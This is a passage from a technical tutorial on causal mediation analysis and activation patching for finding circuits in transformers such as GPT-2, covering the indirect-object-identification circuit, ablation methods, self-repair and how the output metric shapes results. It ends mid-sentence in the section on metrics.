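# Causal mediation analysis for finding circuits in transformers, and how the choice of metric changes the result

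## What causal mediation analysis measures in a transformer

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third, the *mediator*. Epidemiologists and statisticians developed it to study drugs and exposures, and since about 2020 researchers have also used it on language models. In a language model, the first variable is the prompt, the second is the model's prediction of the next word, and the mediator is some piece of the network's internal computation. The researcher overwrites that piece with the value it takes on a different prompt and records how much the prediction changes. Repeating this for many pieces shows which ones contribute to a particular behaviour. A *circuit* is a set of such pieces, and the connections between them, that a researcher claims is responsible for the behaviour.

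GPT-2, the model used in much of the work on this subject, outputs a score for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens. To record how far the prediction moves, a researcher has to reduce those scores to a single number, the *metric*. The metric can be a comparison of two scores, the probability of the right answer, or the change in the whole probability distribution, and these choices do not always identify the same parts of the network.

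### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (768 numbers in GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running vector at each token position that every later part of the network reads from and adds to.

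GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve *attention heads* followed by one *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron). Only attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of information from them to the residual stream. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the tokens with large weights. Its query and key matrices determine where it attends, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It passes that position's vector through a hidden layer of units, called neurons, applies a non-linear function and adds the output back to the stream.

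After the last layer the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the *logits*. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_w e^{\ell_w}}$$

where $\ell_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, so only differences between logits matter.

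Attention heads and MLP layers each add their output to a shared residual stream, so one can draw the model as a graph with these components as nodes and an edge from each node to every later node that reads its output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph of this graph. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller et al., 2024), a survey of the field, points out that the same graph is a causal graph in the statistical sense, in which the prompt is the cause, the output distribution is the effect, and any component between them can be a mediator. A head's output can reach the logits directly through the residual stream or through any of the later heads and MLP layers.

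### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) gives the standard illustration. A drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects recovery both directly and through the aspirin, and one may want to know how much each route contributes.

Write $x$ for the original input and $x'$ for the changed one, and let $z(x)$ be the value that the mediator takes when the input is $x$. Let $M(x, z)$ be the output metric when the input is $x$ and the experimenter holds the mediator at $z$. Then

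$$\text{Total effect} = M(x', z(x')) - M(x, z(x))$$

$$\text{Natural direct effect} = M(x', z(x)) - M(x, z(x))$$

$$\text{Natural indirect effect} = M(x, z(x')) - M(x, z(x))$$

For the direct effect, the patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as he would have taken without it. For the indirect effect, he goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as he would have taken with it. The word "natural" distinguishes this direct effect from a *controlled* direct effect, where the experimenter fixes one dose of aspirin for everybody. James Robins and Sander Greenland developed a counterfactual approach for non-linear settings in 1992. Pearl renamed their "pure" direct effect "natural", as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) recounts.

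These quantities are hard to measure in people because, as Robins and Greenland observed, one would have to test the same patients both with and without the treatment, which is rarely possible. In a neural network, anyone with access to the activations can run the same prompt as often as they like under any intervention, so they can compute the quantities directly from the formulas above.

In a linear model the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. In general they do not, and subtracting both from the total shows what is left over:

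$$\big[M(x', z(x')) - M(x, z(x'))\big] - \big[M(x', z(x)) - M(x, z(x))\big]$$

This is the input's effect with the mediator at its new value, minus the same effect with the mediator at its old value. It is zero if the input's own effect doesn't depend on the mediator's value. This condition is usually called *no interaction*, and *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding* traces it to Robins and Greenland.

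In extreme cases, the two partial effects can sum to much less or much more than the total effect. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and the drug and aspirin cure him only in combination. Treatment cures him, so the total effect is 1, but both partial effects are 0 because neither the drug nor aspirin works alone. Now suppose instead that either one alone would cure him. Both partial effects are then 1, so they sum to 2, but the total effect is still 1. Both kinds of interaction can occur in many places in a transformer, because the attention weights, MLP layers and rescaling steps are all non-linear.

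Pearl also shows that, in every model, the total effect of going from $x$ to $x'$ equals the direct effect of that change minus the indirect effect of going back from $x'$ to $x$. A component thus has two indirect effects, one for each direction, and they can differ in size when there is interaction.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought these definitions to language models, and Mueller and colleagues credit that work with popularising the causal approach in the field. Its subject was gender bias. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", a model can continue with "he" or "she", and the response variable is the ratio of the two probabilities, with the anti-stereotypical word on top:

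$$y = \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})}$$

In their worked example, the model gives "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so $y$ is about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" moves the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, and $y$ rises to about 13.1. Because $y$ varies widely between prompts, Vig and colleagues measured every effect as a proportional change, so the total effect here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. For the indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set one mediator to the value it takes when the prompt has "man".

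The study used individual neurons and attention heads as mediators. It examined neurons at the position of the profession word in 2,873 prompts, built from 17 templates and 169 professions. It examined the attention weights of heads on sentences from Winobias and Winogender, two datasets that test which noun a pronoun refers to. A typical Winobias prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" and "was screaming" as the two continuations compared.

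In GPT-2 small, the average total effect was 112 on the professions prompts and 0.25 on Winobias. In a copy of the model with random weights, the effects were 0.12 and 0.07, so the bias comes from training. The effects were concentrated in a small share of the heads and neurons. Intervening on ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them, and the first six heads that a greedy search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Intervening on about 4% of the neurons also matched the effect of intervening on all of them, and more than half of those neurons were in the word embeddings and the first layer.

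For attention heads, the direct and indirect effects came close to adding up to the total, which surprised Vig and colleagues. They checked the no-interaction condition across all heads and all Winobias examples, and its two sides fell near a straight line with slope 1.04, with a fair amount of scatter ($R^2 = 0.78$). Nothing in the architecture guarantees this for other heads or tasks. For neurons in GPT-2 small, by contrast, the separate indirect effects summed to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together gave an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues read this gap as synergy between neurons.

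Some of that gap may come from the metric. Put the softmax formula into the ratio and the denominators cancel, which leaves

$$\log y = \ell_{\text{he}} - \ell_{\text{she}}$$

The logarithm of the response variable is a logit difference, the metric that most later circuit work adopted. (For the longer Winobias continuations, the response variable uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so its logarithm is a difference of average log-probabilities.) The proportional effect is therefore the exponential of the change in logit difference, minus one. If two neurons each raise the logit difference by 1 and don't influence each other, each has an effect of $e - 1$, about 1.7, on the ratio scale. Together they have an effect of $e^2 - 1$, about 6.4, which is nearly twice the sum of their separate effects, so they appear synergistic on this scale even though they are independent on the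 logit-difference scale. The metric was thus part of the method from the start, and it affects both the size of an effect and what counts as an interaction.

Vig and colleagues repeated their analyses with three other measures, and the effect sizes changed considerably. On Winobias in GPT-2 small, the total effect was 0.25 with the original measure, 0.08 with a difference of normalised probabilities and 0.41 with total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The effect was still relatively concentrated in particular heads and layers, although it was spread more widely under the alternative measures. This is decent evidence of robustness, but a large limitation is that all four measures use only the two candidate answers. The researchers considered extending the comparison to the full vocabulary but decided against it because that would have made the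 effect on gender bias harder to isolate.

People sometimes call this kind of experiment "probing" a model, meaning that they intervene on a component and read the output. In the field, it is at least as common to use "probe" for a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. Causal mediation analysis does not involve training a classifier. Such a classifier can succeed by relying on information that the model holds but never uses, so its success shows only a correlation.

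### Three runs on one sentence

The procedure that most researchers now use for this is *activation patching*. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs of the model. On a sentence about a drink, with one attention head as the mediator, they go like this:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the experimenter stores the output of every head. The right answer is "Mary".
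2. **Corrupted run.** The experimenter changes the second "John" to "Mary" and runs the model again. The sentence has the same length and grammar, but the right answer is now "John".
3. **Patched run.** The model reads the corrupted sentence once more. When the computation reaches the chosen head, the experimenter overwrites its output with the stored one from the clean run, lets everything downstream recompute, and reads the metric.

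If the prediction moves back towards "Mary", the head carries some of the information that distinguishes the two sentences. Repeating the third run for each of the 144 heads gives every head a score.

These scores are indirect effects. With the corrupted sentence as $x$ and the clean sentence as $x'$, patched minus corrupted is the natural indirect effect and clean minus corrupted is the total effect. Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3.5 on the clean run and −3.5 on the corrupted run, and patching one head brings it to −2.1. The indirect effect is then 1.4 out of a total effect of 7, so patching the head restores 20% of the difference. Zhang and Nanda report logit differences on this normalised scale, where 0 is no recovery and 1 is full recovery.

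### A circuit for finding the indirect object

The sentence about John and Mary belongs to a task called *indirect object identification*, or IOI. Wang and colleagues used it in what they believed was the largest end-to-end attempt at the time to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour in a language model. A simple rule for solving the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average, and preferred it in 99.3% of cases. The right name's mean probability was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also uses the task, and reports an accuracy of about 80% for the same model. This is compatible with the 99.3% if the 2026 paper counts an answer as correct only when the right name scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary,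 since the 99.3% only requires it to score higher than the other name.

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, using a refinement of patching that they called *path patching*. Ordinary patching lets a change in one head spread through everything above it. In path patching, the experimenter freezes all the other heads at their original values, so the change can reach its destination only along the residual stream and through MLP layers. (Pearl had already defined path-specific effects of this kind for causal graphs in general.) The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, so there was no duplicate to find. Here a head's "direct effect" on the logits is the part of its influence that bypasses other heads, whereas the direct effect in the formulas above is the part of the prompt's influence that bypasses the mediator.

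The search produced 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | What they do on the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position |
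| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same duplication by another route, attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final token, read the signal from the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from that name |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name |
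| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Do little normally, and take over when the name movers are missing |

The evidence is stronger for some classes of head than for others. In a direct test of copying, a name mover that attended fully to a name would place it among its top five output tokens for more than 95% of input names, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from altered sentences and found two separate signals, one for the position of the repeated name and one for its identity. Inverting the position signal alone took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Inverting both took it to −3.16, so the model favoured the wrong name about as strongly as it had favoured the right one. Other classifications in the table have weaker support. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurred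 attention patterns, and the eight backup heads are defined only as heads outside the other classes whose effect passed a 2% threshold.

The table also leaves out the MLP layers, which the search did not cover. Replacing the outputs of any single MLP layer after the first with averages did little harm, but doing so for all of them at once lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads retain most of the full model's logit difference when averages replace all the other heads, but only if the MLP layers are still running.

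Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they knocked out all three name movers at once, again by replacing their outputs with averages. The logit difference fell by only 5% because later heads changed their outputs and made up for the loss. Because the measured effect of removing a head includes this compensation, it can badly understate the head's contribution in the intact model. The researchers guessed that dropout, which switches off random units during training, had caused this redundancy, but they did not test the idea.

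The circuit's two negative name movers normally lower the logit difference. Patching either one with activations from the three-name sentences raises it, and removing both from the circuit brings it to 4.07, above the intact model's 3.56. But when the name movers are removed, one of the negative heads, 10.7, begins to push towards the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads keep the model from being too confident. Training penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a head that tempers the prediction would reduce the penalty on sentences where the obvious name is wrong. If so, these heads help the model predict text in general, even though the logit difference scores them as harmful.

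## Choosing the contrasting prompt, the replacement activation and the direction of the patch

Wang et al. and Zhang and Nanda both patched attention heads on sentences about John and Mary. Wang et al. took activations from sentences with three unrelated names and put them into a run on the original sentence, whereas Zhang and Nanda changed one name and put activations from the original sentence into a run on the changed one. Choices like these affect which components score highly, whatever metric the researcher uses.

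### What the contrast isolates

Patching a component has an effect only if its activation differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, and using an Italian version of the prompt locates those that track the language. Contrasting "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" locates those that determine which fact about the landmark the model retrieves. A component that registers only that the sentence is about a place has much the same activation for the Colosseum and the Louvre, so it scores near zero on the landmark contrast even if the model couldn't answer without it.

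Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the IOI sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to":

| Names in the corrupted sentence | What changes | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | Which of the two names occurs twice | The identity and the position of the right answer |
| Mary and John … Mary | The two names trade places throughout | The identity of the right answer, but not its position |
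| Alice and Mary … Alice | The repeated name | Where the model represents that name |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | The detection of a duplicate |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name | All components relevant to the task |

They recommend small changes to the prompt when exploring, because these narrow down what each component tracks. To check a finished circuit, they recommend changing everything the circuit is supposed to handle and patching all the components outside it.

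*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, says that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". It uses one contrast that swaps the symbol of the correct option and another that swaps its content, to study the choice of an answer separately from the choice of a letter. *A Implies B* (2024) also uses two contrasts, for logic puzzles in Mistral-7B and two Gemma-2 models. The prompt gives two rules, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", states which of A, B and D are true, and asks about C. Changing the question to E requires a different rule and different facts, so this contrast covers every step of the reasoning. Swapping the order of the two rules doesn't change the answer, and tests only how the model finds the right rule.

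### Gaussian noise and token swaps

The corrupted input can be made by adding noise to the original prompt's embeddings, which avoids having to find a second sentence of the same length. Meng and colleagues (2022) did this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the tokens that name the subject, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings, and then restored clean activations in one part of the network at a time. They called this procedure *causal tracing*. For MLP layers, the largest effects came from the early-middle layers at the last token of the subject, and they concluded that the model retrieves facts there.

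Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with both noise and token swaps on 145 pairs of matched facts, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris and Kinkakuji Temple being in Kyoto. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, while the peak from token swaps was hardly noticeable. Across the settings they tried, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the token-swap peak.

Noise doesn't always exaggerate. In GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Zhang and Nanda found that token swaps gave a sharper peak than noise for addition and subtraction, by a factor of up to four, and that the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication. In another test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from year 1745 to 17" with a number above 45. With logit difference as the metric, both methods picked out heads 7.10, 9.1 and 10.4. The token swap also picked out 6.9 and 8.11, which earlier studies had found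 by more careful methods. Noise missed both and instead picked out 0.9 and 8.10, plus three heads with negative effects.

The height of the factual-recall peak also depends on how many layers the experimenter restores together. Meng and colleagues restored windows of neighbouring layers because single layers had very small effects. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. When they corrupted the prompt with noise, the joint effect for windows of three, five and ten MLP layers peaked at 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. This gap is an interaction between layers. Layers in a window may do a computation together, and restoring them all also stops corrupted information from re-entering between them. A peak for a five-layer window centred on layer 16 is therefore evidence about those five layers jointly. When Zhang and Nanda restored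 single layers, the peak was weak.

To see why noise and swaps differ, Zhang and Nanda looked at the name mover heads in the IOI circuit. On clean sentences, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", they behave the same way with the two names reversed. If noise is added to the second "John" instead, they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda take this as tentative evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism itself.

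The attention figures alone don't establish this. A model that has lost the information about which name occurs twice could divide its attention almost evenly without any mechanism having broken. Their next experiment is more persuasive. The S-inhibition heads supply the name movers with information about which name to avoid, so restoring those heads' clean values should repair the damage if only that information is missing. After a token swap, restoring them brought the logit difference back to 1.04, on the scale where 1 is full recovery. After noise, it recovered to only 0.49 and the name movers' attention didn't return to normal, so something besides the missing information was interfering.

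Duplicate token head 0.10 gives another reason for caution. It normally helps with the task but appeared to harm performance under noise. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

Zhang and Nanda recommend token swaps wherever possible, and noise only where no comparable token exists or the lengths can't be matched. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the effect of noise depends on its strength. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues chose, the model can sometimes still recover the right answer.

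### What to put in place of an activation

A researcher can also use *ablation*, which needs no second prompt and replaces a component's activation with a value meant to carry no information about the task. The usual replacement values differ in what other information they remove.

*Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero. If a head adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt, and later layers depend on it, zeroing the head removes that vector along with anything specific to the prompt. *Mean ablation* keeps the constant part and removes the variation around it, but the mean may be a value that the head never produces. *Resample ablation* copies the activation from another prompt, chosen at random. The component does produce this value, but it carries information about the wrong prompt. *Counterfactual ablation* copies the activation from a matched corrupted prompt,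 as in the experiments above, so it removes only what differs between the two prompts.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement activation can harm the model. *Deletion* removes information that the component carried. *Spoofing* inserts false information, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or can contradict what other components carry. To measure how much a component matters, we want the effect of deletion, but the change in output includes both effects.

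Li and Janson's answer is *optimal ablation*, which replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage (change to the model's output) on average over the task's prompts. They find this constant by gradient descent. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. They conclude that any damage beyond this minimum is due to spoofing.

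The table compares the damage from different methods of ablating each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The third column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components agrees with the ranking from counterfactual ablation. The last column shows the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from that row's method, for the median component.

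| Method | Replacement value | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal damage as a share of this method's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | Average over the task's prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | Value on another random prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual mean | Average over corrupted prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | Fitted constant | 0.907 | 100% |
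| Counterfactual | Value on the matched corrupted prompt | 1 | 88.9% |

By construction, the optimal constant does less damage than zero, the mean or a resampled value, so the last column isn't evidence for the method, though it does show how much more damage the other replacements do. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation is better evidence, since nothing forces the results from a fitted constant to agree with those from a carefully matched prompt. Zero ablation agrees least with counterfactual ablation. Counterfactual ablation is itself an imperfect standard. The matched prompt shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement can leak useful information about the original, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write such a prompt.

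Li and Janson also redid causal tracing with a fitted constant in place of the subject's embeddings. Noise had lowered the average probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL from 30.6% to 12.3%, and the constant lowered it to 8.7%. They then restored windows of five attention layers at the last token of the prompt. With the constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the best window under noise recovered 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Li and Janson fitted a separate constant for each window to maximise the recovery from restoring it, which partly explains the high peak and makes the low scores elsewhere more convincing. Three single layers (30, 32 and 34) each recovered more than 8%, which suggests that windows aren't always necessary.

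Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer another way to compare replacement values. Let a component have the activation $a(x)$ on one prompt and $a(x')$ on its matched partner. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Then a replacement value $v$ amounts to a dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

The dose is 1 at the clean value, −1 at the partner's value, and 0 at the midpoint, where the component no longer distinguishes the two prompts.

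Suppose a neuron has the value 5 when a statement is true and 3 when it is false. The dose is 1 at the neuron's original value and −1 at its value for the contrasting statement. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −4, far beyond the value for a false statement. On the false statement the dose is +4, so the same intervention exaggerates the signal it was supposed to remove. Mean ablation does better here if the mean is 4, because the dose is then 0 for both statements. But for another pair of statements, with values of 4.3 and 4.1, a mean of 4 gives the first statement a dose of −2. The same ablation method can therefore vary in strength, and even direction, from prompt to prompt.

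Large perturbations put the model into states it doesn't normally enter. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many intervention methods often produce activations outside the model's natural range. This isn't always harmful, but it is hard to tell when it is. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses this problem by making small edits to a pretrained model, adding pathways that have no effect on the test prompts. Because the researchers know which pathways they added, they can check whether a warning method flags the misleading interventions. The same paper cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations. This is another reason to prefer a corrupted prompt that differs from the clean one as little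 as the question allows.

### Noising and denoising

With a clean and a corrupted prompt in hand, the experimenter can patch in either direction. *Denoising* puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and measures how much of the behaviour returns. *Noising* puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and measures how much of the behaviour is lost. Write $c$ for the clean prompt and $k$ for the corrupted one, with $M$ and $z$ as before:

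$$\text{Noising effect} = M(c, z(c)) - M(c, z(k))$$

$$\text{Denoising effect} = M(k, z(c)) - M(k, z(k))$$

These are the component's indirect effects in the two directions. Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction term in Pearl's decomposition.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two small circuits. In both, components A and B feed into C, which determines the output. A and B are each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

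In an AND gate, C is 1 only if both inputs, A and B, are 1. Noising A in the clean run changes the inputs from (1, 1) to (0, 1), so C falls from 1 to 0. Noising B has the same effect on C. Denoising A in the corrupted run gives (1, 0), and C stays at 0 because B is still corrupted. Denoising B alone also leaves C at 0, so denoising one input at a time misses both.

In an OR gate, C is 1 if at least one input is 1. Noising only A gives (0, 1), and C stays at 1 because B is still clean. The same happens when only B is noised, so noising one input at a time misses both. Denoising A gives (1, 0), and C rises from 0 to 1.

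Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third case, the ADDER gate, where C is the sum of its inputs:

| Gate | C in the clean run | C in the corrupted run | Effect of noising A | Effect of denoising A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

By symmetry, the figures for B are the same. The AND gate corresponds to the case where the drug and the aspirin cure only when taken together, and the OR gate to the case where either one is enough.

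The table applies when the experimenter resets the model after each patch. If earlier patches stay in place, as they do in some search methods, noising finds only one of an OR gate's two inputs. Noising A has no effect, so the search discards A and leaves it corrupted. Noising B then breaks the behaviour, so the search keeps B. If the search had started with B, it would have kept A instead.

Researchers often say that noising shows which components are necessary and denoising shows which are sufficient. "Sufficient" can mislead, because a late component's clean activation already reflects the earlier computation it depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron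 alone restores the answer, although the head and both words are still corrupted, because the neuron's stored value was computed from their clean versions. Noising finds the neuron, the head and both words. A set of components that passes the denoising test may therefore be only a cross-section of the circuit.

Chen and colleagues used noising and denoising to sort the connections in GPT-2 small on IOI. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. They then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. For AND gates, removing two connections changed it about as much as removing one. For ADDER gates, removing two changed it much more than removing one. For OR gates, removing one changed it little, which was nearly guaranteed because noising had failed to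 find those connections. The labelling did not determine what a second removal would do for AND and ADDER gates.

The labels also match the known roles of the heads fairly well. AND gates mostly combine heads with different functions, while OR gates almost always combine heads with the same function. But the sorting depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections, so Chen and colleagues gave the two circuits about the same number of connections.

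### Backup heads and self-repair

OR gates also occur in practice. The backup heads that take over when the name movers are missing are one example of what researchers call *self-repair*. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues describe self-repair at the level of whole layers. When they knocked out one attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer increased its effect. They found this surprising because it protects the model against a kind of damage that never occurs in use.

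Heimersheim and Nanda suggest treating a head and its backup as a leaky OR gate. They cite McGrath and colleagues' estimate that compensation restores about 70% of the amount the original component added to a logit. The remaining 30% is usually enough for noising to detect the component, though its score will be much too low.

The amount of repair varies too much to correct for. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in models of several families and sizes, using text from the full training distribution instead of a single task. Repair was incomplete overall and varied widely from prompt to prompt, sometimes overshooting the original effect. They identified two mechanisms that contribute to it. One is the rescaling step before the logits, whose scaling factor changes when a head's output is removed. The other is *anti-erasure*,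 in which a small set of neurons that normally opposes a head's output stops doing so when the head is ablated.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of what looks like repair is of the second kind, and that the model isn't reacting to damage at all. On their account, some later components always push against an earlier one, in proportion to the strength of its signal. Removing the signal removes the opposition, and the researcher sees the later component apparently come to the rescue. They call such a component a *counterweight*. If $E(\lambda)$ is its contribution to the right answer when the earlier component has the dose $\lambda$, then

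$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

with a constant $b$ and a negative slope $\gamma$. A component that switched on in an emergency would instead stay flat until the signal fell below some level and then rise.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. They varied the dose to these neurons and measured 81 later units. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ reasonably well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. The negative name movers seem to fit the same pattern,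 since their effect weakens when the name movers are ablated.

This is good evidence that a standing opposition exists, but weaker evidence that it accounts for self-repair in general. The main experiments cover one task and one output position. Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may differ in other units. The straight line also stops fitting at doses beyond −1, where the response levels off, and zero ablation can easily produce such doses.

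The two accounts imply different patching results. If a backup works like an OR gate, noising the original head has little effect and denoising it has the full effect. If instead a head raises the logit difference by 3 and a counterweight responds by lowering it by 2, noising the head removes both contributions, for a net loss of 1, and denoising it restores both, for a net gain of 1. The two directions then agree, but both understate the head's own contribution. Running both on the same head would therefore help to tell a true backup from a counterweight. *A Implies B* states that a weak indirect effect means a component is unimportant. When the effect is defined by noising, as it is in that paper, this rule fails for either input of an OR gate and can fail for a head with a strong counterweight.

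### Heads, positions and single paths

The last choice is how much of the model to overwrite at once. The coarsest option is the whole residual stream at one layer and one token position, which shows where in the sentence the relevant information is at each depth. A finer option is the output of a single head or MLP layer, at one position or at every position. An even finer option is only a head's queries, keys or values.

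*A Implies B* shows the benefit of patching a head's queries and values separately. In Gemma-2-9B, patching the queries of head 11 in layer 19 had a large effect, so the question determines where this head attends. On average, it put more than 85% of its attention on the conclusion of the relevant rule. For head 6 in layer 23, only the values mattered. It attends to the same place whichever variable the question names, and passes on whatever information is there. Patching the full output of these heads would have shown that both matter, but not that the first locates the rule and the second moves the result.

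None of these patches shows how a component's effect reaches the output. Suppose patching a component A changes the output, and so does patching a later component B. A might act only through B, or it might act on the output directly while B reads A's signal and amplifies or dampens it. Patching A or B gives the same kind of result in both cases.

*Path patching* tells them apart. Wang and colleagues used it for the IOI circuit, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, put it in a more general form. To noise only the connection from A to a later component C:

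1. Run the model on both prompts and store all the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with A at its corrupted value. Hold every other component between A and C at its clean value, and record the value that C takes.
3. Run the clean prompt once more with C at this recorded value. Let everything after C recompute, and read the metric.

If A influences C only through B, the second step leaves C unchanged and the effect is zero. If A influences C directly, C changes. The same procedure separates a head's direct effect from the effect that counteracts it. In the counterweight example, patching only the direct path from the head to the logits gives an effect of 3, while ordinary patching gives 1.

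The drawback of path patching is the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other, and three times as many connections if you count queries, keys and values separately. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise patching the residual stream first, then smaller components where that has an effect, and finally using path patching to find which of those components interact.

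## What each output metric counts

A head can matter because the model relies on it to rank "Mary" above "John" or to predict a name at all. The formulas for the common metrics show why they treat these two cases differently.

### Definitions and patching effects

Let $r$ be the right answer ("Mary") and $w$ a wrong one ("John"). In the run under study, token $v$ has logit $\ell_v$ and probability $q(v)$. Its probability in the clean run is $p(v)$.

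| Metric | Formula | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | $\ell_r - \ell_w$ | Any number |
| Probability | $q(r)$ | 0 to 1 |
| Log probability | $\log q(r) = \ell_r - \log \sum_v e^{\ell_v}$ | 0 or less |
| Accuracy | 1 if $r$ has the highest logit, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 on each prompt |
| KL divergence from the clean run | $\sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$ | 0 or more |

For the first four, the noising and denoising formulas already given apply directly. KL divergence measures distance from the clean run, so a larger value is worse. Using $-\mathrm{KL}$ as the metric $M$ fixes this. Since the clean run has zero divergence from itself, the two effects are

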